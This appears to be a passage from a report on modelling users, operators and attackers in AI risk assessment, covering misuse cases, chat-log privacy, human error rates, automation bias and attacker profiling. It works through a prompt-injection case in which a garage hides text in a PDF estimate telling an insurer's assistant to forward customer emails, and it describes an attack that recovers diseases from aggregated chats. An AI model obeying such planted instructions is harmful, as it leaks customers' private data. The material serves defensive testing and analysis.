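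> Martin handles forty motor claims a day. He uploads each garage's estimate to an AI assistant, asks for a summary, and opens the original only if the total looks high. The assistant can also read his inbox and send emails for him. He is wary of links from strangers, but it has never occurred to him that a PDF could give the assistant instructions.

Every detail that affects the assessment should come from the evidence. If the analyst is only guessing that Martin doesn't check the originals, they should mark this as a guess and watch a few people work.

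To write a misuse case, she takes one function that Martin uses and asks how it could lead to harm. Grosse and Ebert describe a similar situation, in which an employee uploads an external PDF to a chatbot with access to email. The file may be harmless and the chatbot may resist manipulation, but combining external files with email access gives an attacker a possible way in.

| Part of the misuse case | Entry |
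|---|---|
| Function | Summarise an uploaded document |
| User | Martin, who means no harm |
| Attacker | A dishonest garage owner who wants other customers' details |
| Action | Hides text in an estimate telling the assistant to forward recent claims emails |
| Result | Customers' names, addresses and bank details leave the company |
| Evidence | 900 outside PDFs a month; email access in the settings; interviews about summaries |
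| Still unknown | Whether the assistant obeys hidden text; whether any garage would try this |

Giving the user a separate row keeps the honest person in the record. Analysts can also use the same persona to describe a case with no attacker. For example, if the assistant is down one afternoon, Martin may upload the estimate to a public chatbot from his personal account.

Software can do some of this work. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), Microsoft researchers had a model read all of a user's conversations and write a brief profile of that user before classifying them. Such a profile resembles a persona but describes a real person, so an analyst who starts from these profiles should combine many of them and leave out details that could identify anyone.

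### What monitoring costs users

Reading people's conversations with a chatbot intrudes on their privacy even if nothing leaks. In the survey on privacy norms, 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they rated it more sensitive than the contents of their emails. Employees who think their manager reads their prompts may stop asking awkward but useful questions, or switch to personal accounts that the company cannot see. Users' chats may already be exposed to more parties than they realise. In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), 17 of the 20 chatbots tested contacted outside companies during ordinary chats, most often for advertising.

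Logs can still expose people after names are removed. Zaman and Garimella took out the messages in which users described themselves, then had a model infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical topics with men, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Personas that a model infers from redacted logs may therefore misrepresent the users.

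In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to logs only if they count as personal data, which excludes anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) propose that data is safely anonymous if no one can reasonably isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual from it. Data that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but establishing this requires further analysis.

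Whether chats count as personal data can also depend on who holds them. Chats without account names may be anonymous to an independent researcher but personal to the company that can match them to accounts. A consultant who analyses them on the company's behalf must treat them as personal data too. Following a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, the company must also tell users, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. An insurer that plans to bring in outside analysts should work out these obligations before it collects the logs. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that conversations are inherently hard to anonymise, and that their holders should restrict access and keep less data instead of relying on superficial redaction.

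Aggregation helps protect privacy because analysts see descriptions of groups instead of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups from a run over 5,000 conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio against an attacker who adds conversations to the data. They used invented medical chats and assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker recovered the target's disease in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when naming one.

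Anthropic considers such an attack extremely difficult in practice, partly because the company does not reveal the sampling period until a study is over. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues answer that users' privacy then depends mainly on the attack being impractical. Their results suggest that larger sets of chats are harder to attack. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, the attack recovered only 2% of the diseases, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. But the 65% result came from a run over about 1,000 chats, which is closer to what a small company would have.

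Google's system, Urania, offers a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, add random noise when they group conversations and count keywords, and write each summary from the most frequent keywords alone. The guarantee, known as differential privacy, compares two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one conversation:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the analysis, E is any set of possible results, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The smaller ε is, the less any one conversation can affect what the company publishes. Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept ε at or below 0.04. Since e^0.04 is about 1.04, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any result by about 4% at most, leaving δ aside. The protection is weaker for someone with many conversations in the data. With fifty conversations, the exponent could reach 2, and the probability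 of a result could change by a factor of about 7.4. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a related system that adds secure hardware so outsiders can check how the server processes the data.

All of these protections hide what is rare, which is often what a threat analyst is looking for. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results. Aggregation therefore answers the privacy objection well when the analyst is studying normal use. To investigate a suspected attack, someone still has to read a user's conversations. At the online shop that person would be the administrator, who is one of the people the assessment is supposed to cover.

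## How do analysts model the people who build, run and supervise the system?

The shop's administrator is easier to study than its customers, because she does a known job and an analyst can watch her do it. Even so, analysts tend to leave operators out when they calculate risk. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) reviewed standards, textbooks and research on risk evaluation and found no formula with an explicit term for how well the operators, their organisation and the AI system work together.

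Larger organisations have several kinds of operator, and a single model will not describe them all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example. A radiologist corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer watches for drift, a change in the AI's performance over time, and may eventually retrain the AI. A compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. The radiologist is unlikely to spot drift from a single scan, and by the time the designer sees it, some patients may already have received a wrong report.

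### What builders know about attacks

Three older studies asked the people who build machine learning systems what they knew about attacks. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) and had them draw their systems. Participants often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems, but they thought about whole workflows, while most academic research at the time looked at single models.

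Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023) and found that the number of defences an organisation had in place depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. For *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why defences were missing. The reasons included lack of knowledge, difficulty judging their own risk, and employers who rewarded other goals.

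All three studies predate the wide use of AI agents, so they are a poor guide to what developers know about prompt injection today. They are still useful for planning an interview. A developer who has never heard of data poisoning can explain where the training data comes from and who is allowed to change it, so an analyst will learn more by asking about that than by reading out a list of attacks.

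### Breaking a job into steps

Analysts use task analysis to find the points in a job where someone could make a mistake. *Human Factors Design Methods Review* (Salmon, Stanton and Walker, 2003) describes hierarchical task analysis, in which the analyst writes down the overall goal and divides it into smaller and smaller goals until the steps are detailed enough to examine. A "plan" records the order of the steps and any conditions, such as "if the totals differ, refer the claim".

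SHERPA, a method designed for industries such as nuclear power and petrochemicals, starts from this list of steps. The analyst classifies each step as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication, and then goes through the errors for that type. For example, a person may omit a check, do only part of it, do it at the wrong time or check the wrong thing.

Suppose the insurance company now lets its AI assistant recommend a payment on each motor claim, and a reviewer must approve the payment before the company pays. Part of an analysis of the reviewer's task might look like this.

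| Step | Type | What could go wrong | Result | Later chance to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the garage's estimate | Retrieval | She skips it and reads only the assistant's summary | She has nothing to compare the summary with | When she compares the totals |
| Compare the two totals | Check | She misreads a figure, or skips the check because the sum looks normal | Wrong payment | Monthly audit |
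| Check the bank details | Check | She does it after releasing the payment | Money goes to the wrong account | None |
| Approve, correct or refer | Selection | She approves a claim she meant to refer | Wrong payment | Monthly audit |
| Record the reason for a correction | Communication | She leaves it blank | Developers do not learn that the assistant repeats an error | None |

The last column helps the analyst decide what to fix. A late check of the bank details is serious because no later step will stop the loss. A change to the equipment would be more dependable here than a reminder. For example, the software could hold every payment until she has completed the check. SHERPA also prompts the analyst to consider changes to training, procedures and the organisation.

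In SHERPA, the analyst rates an error's probability as low if the error has never been known to happen, medium if it has happened before, and high if it happens often. This rule works poorly for a new AI system because there is no record of past errors. If an assistant went live last week and nobody has yet approved a bad recommendation from it, the analyst would rate that error as low, along with every other error. An analyst should mark such probabilities as unknown, or use evidence from a similar job.

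Salmon and colleagues report encouraging evidence on SHERPA's validity, but note that the method does not model the thinking behind an error and that different analysts may make different predictions. The table shows that the reviewer might skip the estimate, but not why. To explain that, the analyst has to look at the conditions she works in.

### Putting a number on a mistake

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make a given mistake. One of the simpler methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams introduced in 1985. The analyst chooses the generic type of task that fits best, which supplies a base error rate. She then identifies the adverse conditions. Each has a multiplier, the most by which it could raise the error rate, and she judges what share of that maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1. The calculation is:

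error probability = base rate × [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1]

When several adverse conditions apply, the analyst multiplies by one bracket for each. A share of 0 makes the bracket equal to 1, so the condition has no effect, while a share of 1 applies the full multiplier.

Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, print the method's tables. A routine, highly practised and rapid task that needs relatively little skill has a base rate of 0.02, or two errors in a hundred attempts. A shortage of time to detect and correct errors has a multiplier of 11. Comparing two totals fits that type of task. If the analyst judges that the reviewer's daily quota produces 40% of the maximum effect of time pressure, the result is:

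0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] = 0.02 × 5 = 0.10

She would get about one comparison in ten wrong. If nobody checks her work independently, a second condition applies, with a multiplier of 3. At a share of 0.5, this condition doubles the estimate to 0.20.

The 0.10 is the chance of an error each time she compares two totals, not the chance of a wrong payment. If the assistant gets 1% of totals wrong and she misses a tenth of those, one claim in a thousand goes out with a wrong total. At 200 claims a day, that is about one a week. This estimate holds only if she is equally likely to miss any wrong total, and she will probably miss more of the plausible ones.

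The result is also much less exact than it looks. HEART gives a range of 0.007 to 0.045 around the base rate of 0.02, so the estimate of 0.10 could be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.225. The choice of task type matters even more. An analyst who judged that the reviewer gives the task "scant attention" would start from 0.09 and end at 0.45. Starting from the rate for a complex task, 0.16, and applying both conditions gives 1.6, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. According to Salmon and colleagues, HEART offers little guidance on choosing the task type or the share, and it does not account for the way conditions affect one another.

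### Do the old error rates carry over?

HEART began in nuclear and chemical plants, and analysts have since used it in rail, aviation and healthcare. *Estimating the impact of label design*, for example, applies it to giving medicines. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked the multipliers against about 25,000 papers and other sources. Only 180 papers met their criteria, which included usable error data and at least ten participants per condition. They kept 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, revised six, and added time of day and distraction, which has a multiplier of up to 4. Williams was checking his own method, and he and Bell used expert judgement to handle outliers.

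This is reasonable support for carrying over the effects of working conditions, since a hurried payment reviewer is under much the same strain as a hurried control room operator. Bell and Williams say the open question is how large the effects are, rather than whether they exist or how they compare with each other. In a validation exercise that Salmon and colleagues describe, 30 assessors used HEART or one of two similar methods to estimate known error rates. The estimates of 23 assessors correlated significantly with the real rates, but estimates can correlate well and still all be too low.

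The base rates are harder to transfer. Someone who supervises an AI system may approve hundreds of good outputs for each bad one, and HEART has no condition for a machine that is usually right. The closest conditions it lists are a mismatch between perceived and real risk, with a multiplier of 4, and a low signal-to-noise ratio, with a multiplier of 10.

HEART is therefore safer for comparing two versions of a job than for predicting losses. If the insurer cuts the quota so that the share of time pressure falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the factor multiplying the base rate drops from 5 to 3, and the predicted error rate falls by 40% whatever the base rate is.

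### Approving what a machine proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that this bias is especially likely when the system is reliable, because paying attention to something else is then rational. If nothing bad happens for a while, people may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. The opposite error, rejecting correct outputs, can occur when people distrust a system or overrate themselves.

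Expertise only partly protects people from automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. When it was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. Wrong suggestions were far more frequent than they would be with a good system, which might have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual.

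AI agents create a new version of the reviewer's job. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do not approve everything automatically. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, and users may reject one because they want the work done differently rather than because it seems unsafe.

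Nearly half of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An analyst should therefore check the settings before believing a company policy that "a person approves every action".

To find out what people miss, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

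The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code may do better. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but people who had clicked through 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful to begin with. Anthropic was also testing a feature it was about to make the default. Its data from real use provide weaker support for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier, but users had not been randomly assigned to either mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

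The experiment is also an informal test of HEART. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. An analyst who treated approval as a routine task would start from an error probability of 0.02, and even time pressure at full strength would raise it only to 0.22. She could reach 0.86 by starting from 0.09, the value for a task given scant attention, and adding severe time pressure, but she would be unlikely to choose those values without already knowing the result. A company would get a better estimate by planting a few harmless test cases among the requests.

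### Four conditions for effective supervision

A supervisor's job is to catch bad outputs and stop them. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person does this effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. The examples in the table apply these conditions to the insurer's reviewer.

| Condition | Meaning | How the reviewer could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge ("epistemic access") | She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it | The screen shows the recommended sum but not the estimate |
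| Power to intervene ("causal power") | She can change the system or its effects | Her correction arrives after the bank has sent the money |
| Self-control | She can choose the right action and carry it out | After six hours of near-identical claims, her mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on the number of claims she clears |

Sterz and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that a person can reliably prevent a harm only if some action would prevent it, she knows which action, she can take it, and she wants to. In their view, meeting the first three conditions also makes her morally responsible for the outcome. They don't test the conditions in an experiment, and they leave open how much of each is enough, because supervising a factory robot requires different things from supervising a university admissions system.

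In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured feelings of responsibility, not which group would have prevented more crashes. The results suggest that an approval button weakens more than one condition at once when the person has no real alternative to pressing it.

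The conditions are a good guide for an analyst's interviews and observation because each failure has a different remedy. Training may give the reviewer knowledge, but it will not help if she has no way to stop a payment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) examines how the user interface can support oversight, and warns that automation can lead to over-reliance, poorer awareness of the situation and loss of skill. One possible remedy is to have the reviewer reach her own judgement before she sees the assistant's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues note that making people think about a case first seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer somewhat, but also makes them like the system less.

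Measures meant to improve human review can backfire. A reviewer who must justify her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report only when she overrules the assistant, she may approve a payment she doubts because she cannot think of a good enough reason to reject it.

Gaube and colleagues judge supervision by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The insurer can learn that its reviewer is failing by counting missed errors, and the four conditions help it find out why.

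### Scoring a team with trustSense

An organisation with many operators may want a score instead of a set of interviews. *trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025) presents an online tool that produces one, with separate questionnaires for technical teams, professionals who use AI in their decisions, and security staff. Respondents answer questions on twelve traits, including threat awareness, integrity, resilience, motivation and adherence to policy. A thirteenth dimension, technical proficiency, varies with the role. All thirteen count equally.

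The result is a score for the whole team, with no individual scores for supervisors. In teams of up to about eight people, the manager collects views at a meeting and submits one agreed response. Members of larger teams answer through a shared anonymous link. Each person's browser calculates a score, and the server keeps only the running total and the number of responses. An assessor can then use the team's average to adjust a risk rating.

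In a pilot at a European healthcare provider with an AI diagnostic tool, the technical team scored 3.9 out of 5 and the security team 3.5. The technical team's weak points were resilience and openness to outside intervention. The security team scored lower on motivation, which Kioskli and colleagues attribute to fatigue from its workload. Management arranged training and mentoring, and three months later the weak scores had risen by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

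The rise came from the teams' own answers, and people who have just attended a resilience workshop may simply rate their resilience higher. The main test of the software used scripts that submitted invented answers. It showed that better answers produce better scores, but could not show that teams with better scores make fewer mistakes. Kioskli and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on self-reports and the lack of evidence linking scores to incidents. They all work for trustilio, which developed the tool.

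Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. A team that scores 4 on twelve dimensions and 1 on the thirteenth averages 3.8, which looks healthy even if the 1 is for integrity. If Sterz and colleagues are right that a supervisor needs all four conditions, strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another, and the lowest score matters more than the mean. The small-team procedure also asks staff to discuss their weaknesses in a meeting with their manager, where few will admit that they skip the second reading.

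### Insiders who mean harm

Questionnaires and interviews are poor ways to find an operator who means harm. A malicious supervisor can cause particular damage. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. She may have all the knowledge, power and self-control that the job requires.

Personnel security tries to identify such people before and after an employer gives them access. US security clearance guidelines focus mainly on pressures, loyalties and past conduct, such as debts, foreign ties, drug use, criminal behaviour and earlier mishandling of protected information. None of these shows that someone will do harm. Most people in debt never steal, and the clerk who planted a payment rule for her cousin might have had none of these warning signs on her record.

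Personality is an even weaker basis. Kioskli, Mouratidis and Polemi (2023), in *Bringing Humans at the Core of Cybersecurity*, knew of no research on how the profiles of security staff affect their attention, accuracy or decisions at work. If researchers have not established how such profiles relate to everyday performance, an employer has little reason to trust them to predict something as rare as sabotage.

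Harmful employees are so rare that even a very good personality test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose ten of a company's 10,000 employees will deliberately cause serious harm, and a test identifies 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 10% of the rest. It would flag eight of the ten and miss two, and it would also flag 999 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be a real threat.

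An analyst can avoid most of this guesswork by asking what any one person in a given post could do alone, and how soon someone else would notice. At the insurer, one clerk can change a document that determines payments, and the reviewer sees only the assistant's recommendation. A rule that a second person must approve changes to that document applies whoever holds the job, and would also catch some typing errors. The second person needs time to read the changes, or they will approve nearly all of them, as the reviewer already does with 97% of recommendations.

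## How do analysts describe attackers who have not yet acted?

Analysts can study the insurer's clerk by looking at her job, but the dishonest garage owner from the earlier misuse case is harder to study because he may not exist, and would not agree to an interview if he did. They describe people like him in an attacker profile, which sets out their skill, knowledge, resources, time, access and aims.

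### Goal, knowledge and access

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning usually record only the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model and access to it. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), which Vassilev and colleagues wrote, follows this pattern. The attacker may want to stop a model working, make it give wrong answers, or learn private facts about the model or its training data. Knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box, with "grey-box" attacks in between. A grey-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. For models that classify or predict, the taxonomy lists six kinds of access or control:

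- inserting or changing training data
- choosing the labels on training examples
- changing the model's parameters
- changing the source code
- altering the inputs that the finished model receives
- sending queries and seeing the answers

This description suits engineers who are testing a defence. They often assume a white-box attacker to learn how the system copes with the worst case. It is less useful for deciding who might attack, because it leaves out money, time, organisation and motive. The garage owner wants private data, knows nothing about the model's internals and controls one document that the model will read. A gang with thirty members and a year to spend would have the same description if it sent the same PDF.

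Some researchers have tried to account for the burden an attack places on the attacker. In evasion attacks, the usual measure of this burden is how much the attacker changes the input. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) adds computing time, with a weight that depends on the attacker. The weight might be 2 for someone with little computing power and 0 for someone with plenty, and standard tests in effect always use 0. Some attacks turned out to be impractical once the researchers counted time. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) also counts hardware, skilled staff, fees for each query and the effort of researching the target. An attacker bears some of this burden even if he gives up before attacking.

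### RAND's five classes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, covers the theft of a model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run a copy. It defines five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and gives figures for attackers' staff, time and money.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
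| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking equipment |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
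| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so the same people can appear in more than one. An experienced hacker who sends an identical attack to thousands of companies is running an OC1 operation, even if she could do more against a chosen target. RAND estimates that each of the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for a handful of top-priority operations.

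To turn the classes into security advice, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and consulted experts on how feasible each would be for each class, scored from 1 to 5. Each score is roughly the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. The scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, not calculated averages. Experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two highest classes, whose operations often stay secret for years. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the matching class could plausibly carry out the attack.

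RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in funding, expertise, staff and access. The drawback is clearest in OC3, which combines hacker groups with insiders because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. The insurer's clerk would be in OC3 although she has no budget, helpers or hacking skill. The defences needed against the two groups overlap only partly, so a company could have excellent protection against outside hackers and still let her edit the payment rules alone.

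*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applied the same definitions to the theft of techniques and know-how. Its experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tricking employees. These routes rely mainly on the defender's mistakes, so the attacker's class makes little difference. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* extends the classes beyond theft, using them to choose scenarios for estimating cyber risk.

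### What AI developers write about attackers

Many AI developers publish safety policies that name the dangerous abilities they will test a model for and the safeguards they will add if it has them. James Zhang examined twelve such policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026, for his master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. He extracted every description of an attacker who might use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and found such descriptions from at least eight developers.

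| Developer | Attackers described | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing | Education, time and money |
| Amazon | A non-expert; a moderately skilled hacker with undergraduate-level understanding | Education |
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Education, for the first group |
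| Microsoft | Low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert attackers | Education, for some of them |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; professional hackers; terrorists | Very little |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience; "even a determined actor" | Rough level of biology |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors"; "well-resourced state actors" | Whether the attacker is a state |
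| Meta | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled attackers; a "well-resourced group" | Very little |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | None | Nothing |

Outsiders cannot check whether a developer tested for a "well-resourced" attacker, because the term has no figure attached. A developer that spends $2,000 trying to get dangerous help from its model and one that spends $2 million can both report that they did. Microsoft's policy calls for tests to reflect the resources available to real attackers, and Meta and OpenAI express similar aims. These aims are sensible, but nobody has specified the budget that testers would need to match.

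Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, most need clear assumptions about attackers because they cannot recall a model after release. James Zhang found that major developers of these models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no description of attackers. Their testing may also be limited. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that most met none of the four approaches they propose and only one met all four.

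### Six attributes instead of one scale

James Zhang proposes that developers describe attackers by six separate attributes. Each has five tiers, except infrastructure, which has four.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | Types prompts into existing products | Achieves things with AI that the field thought impossible | STIX, a standard format for sharing information about attackers |
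| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery and innovates | Theories of how people acquire skill and practical know-how |
| Organisational capacity (C1–C5) | One person, or up to four who share all the work | An institution of 100 or more | A study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation |
| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Public resources only | Large, permanent facilities | The Diamond Model, a method of analysing computer intrusions |
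| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Costs of past attacks |
| Time horizon (T1–T5) | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Records of terrorist planning and computer intrusions |

The middle tiers mark changes in what an attacker can do. In technical sophistication, for example, an attacker at S2 runs their own copy of a model, one at S3 builds tools and automated workflows around it, and one at S4 alters its weights. In infrastructure, an attacker at I2 relies on borrowed access, such as a university laboratory that can lock them out, while one at I3 controls the facilities they use.

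He followed a published method for building taxonomies, which begins with the purpose of the classification. He chose to classify the capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI. He then looked for themes that recurred in four sources: RAND's five classes, another RAND report on biological risks from AI agents, an analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of a cyberattack, the Cyber Kill Chain. He took the tiers for four attributes mainly from existing theories and used data for money and time.

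The financial tiers are based mainly on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks, which cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, fall in the tier from $50,000 to $1 million. The tier boundaries were then compared with current prices for computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. This method is better than choosing arbitrary round numbers, but the cost of a bombing is weak evidence about the cost of attacking a chatbot.

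The evidence for the time tiers is weaker still. Part of it comes from 272 terrorism cases with usable dates, which measure preparation. The rest is Mandiant's data on how long hackers went unnoticed after breaking into a network, with a median of 14 days in 2025. James Zhang treats both only as rough guides.

Describing attackers by separate attributes is useful because those with similar overall ability may need different kinds of help from AI. For example, a radicalised graduate researcher may have expertise and patience but little money, while a criminal group of five may have money and technical fluency but know less about its targets. A tester should check whether AI helps the researcher plan and whether it fills gaps in the group's knowledge. A developer that called both "moderately capable" might run the same test for each.

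The tiers are hard to apply consistently. James Zhang writes that the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which matches S1, but assigns him S2. Zhang describes the criminal group's fluency with AI as intermediate, which is the label for S2, but assigns the group S3. If Zhang can misapply his own taxonomy by a tier, two companies could easily disagree about the same attacker. He assessed the taxonomy himself against thirteen criteria, but did not test whether different analysts would choose the same tiers.

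### A complete profile and the test it produces

The taxonomy covers people who use AI to build weapons or break into computers. It also works for an attack on an AI service if "domain knowledge" means knowledge of how to attack such systems. Suppose the garage owner is one of the insurer's approved repairers and sends it about eight estimates a month. The analyst might write his profile as [S1, P2, C1, I2, F1, T4] and plan the test as follows.

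| Attribute | The garage owner | Test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication: S1 | Uses consumer chatbots | Testers write the hidden text themselves or with a consumer chatbot |
| Prior domain knowledge: P2 | Has read about prompt injection and can follow instructions | Testers get one public article on the subject |
| Organisational capacity: C1 | Works alone | One tester per attempt, with no sharing of results |
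| Operational infrastructure: I2 | Can upload estimates to the insurer's private portal | Attacks arrive as PDFs through the portal; testers never see the assistant's replies |
| Financial capacity: F1 | Will spend a few hundred dollars | A $500 limit on practice with other models |
| Time horizon: T4 | Will keep trying for three months | 24 attempts |

The last setting can change the conclusion. AI evaluators use "pass@5" for a test that counts as a success if at least one of five attempts works, and "pass@100" if there are a hundred attempts. James Zhang points out that the right number depends on the attacker's time and money. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

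1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the hidden text works 2% of the time. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five attempts, 38% with 24 and 87% with 100. An insurer that assumed five attempts would therefore estimate a much lower risk than one that assumed 100, even if both had tested the same assistant.

The insurer should make several hundred attempts to estimate p, then use the formula to find the owner's chance of success in 24 attempts. If the insurer made only 24 attempts itself, at a 2% success rate it would have a 62% chance of seeing no leak. It should also check the assumption that attempts are independent. If a filter removes all hidden text, the owner's last attempt will fail for the same reason as his first. If he learns from his failures, his later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

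A tier alone does not determine the number of attempts. T4 covers one to six months, so an attacker who sends eight estimates a month could make 8 to 48 attempts, with a 15% to 62% chance of success. The analyst also needs to know how many estimates the attacker sends each month, which the insurer can get from its records.

### Attacker personas

The profile leaves out why a garage owner would do this and whether he would stop if he thought the insurer had noticed. James Zhang's taxonomy classifies capacities, so it does not cover motive or fear of getting caught. An attacker persona can include both, but the analyst may make them up, as many teams using Persona non Grata probably did.

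In *Here's Johnny*, Atzeni, Cameroni and colleagues (2011) developed a five-step method for tying each claim about an invented attacker to evidence. They used it for webinos, a European project to run web applications across phones, computers, televisions and cars. One persona was Irwin, a professional software developer who steals intellectual property.

1. **Choose sources.** The team collected court judgments, pleas and sentences for common online crimes, and added published descriptions of attackers and anecdotes from the project's security experts.
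2. **Extract facts.** They went through the material sentence by sentence and wrote down what each passage implied about an attacker. Irwin began as 23 such facts.
3. **Group them.** They put the facts on sticky notes and moved them around until ten stable groups emerged, such as how far an attacker respects agreements.
4. **Argue for each trait.** They turned the groups into claims, such as "Irwin does not respect contracts", and attached the supporting facts.
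5. **Write the story.** They wrote a short narrative that stayed within the claims.

The fourth step uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. Each claim has grounds (the facts behind it), and may have a warrant (the reason those facts support it) and a rebuttal (something that would count against it). A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how certain the team is.

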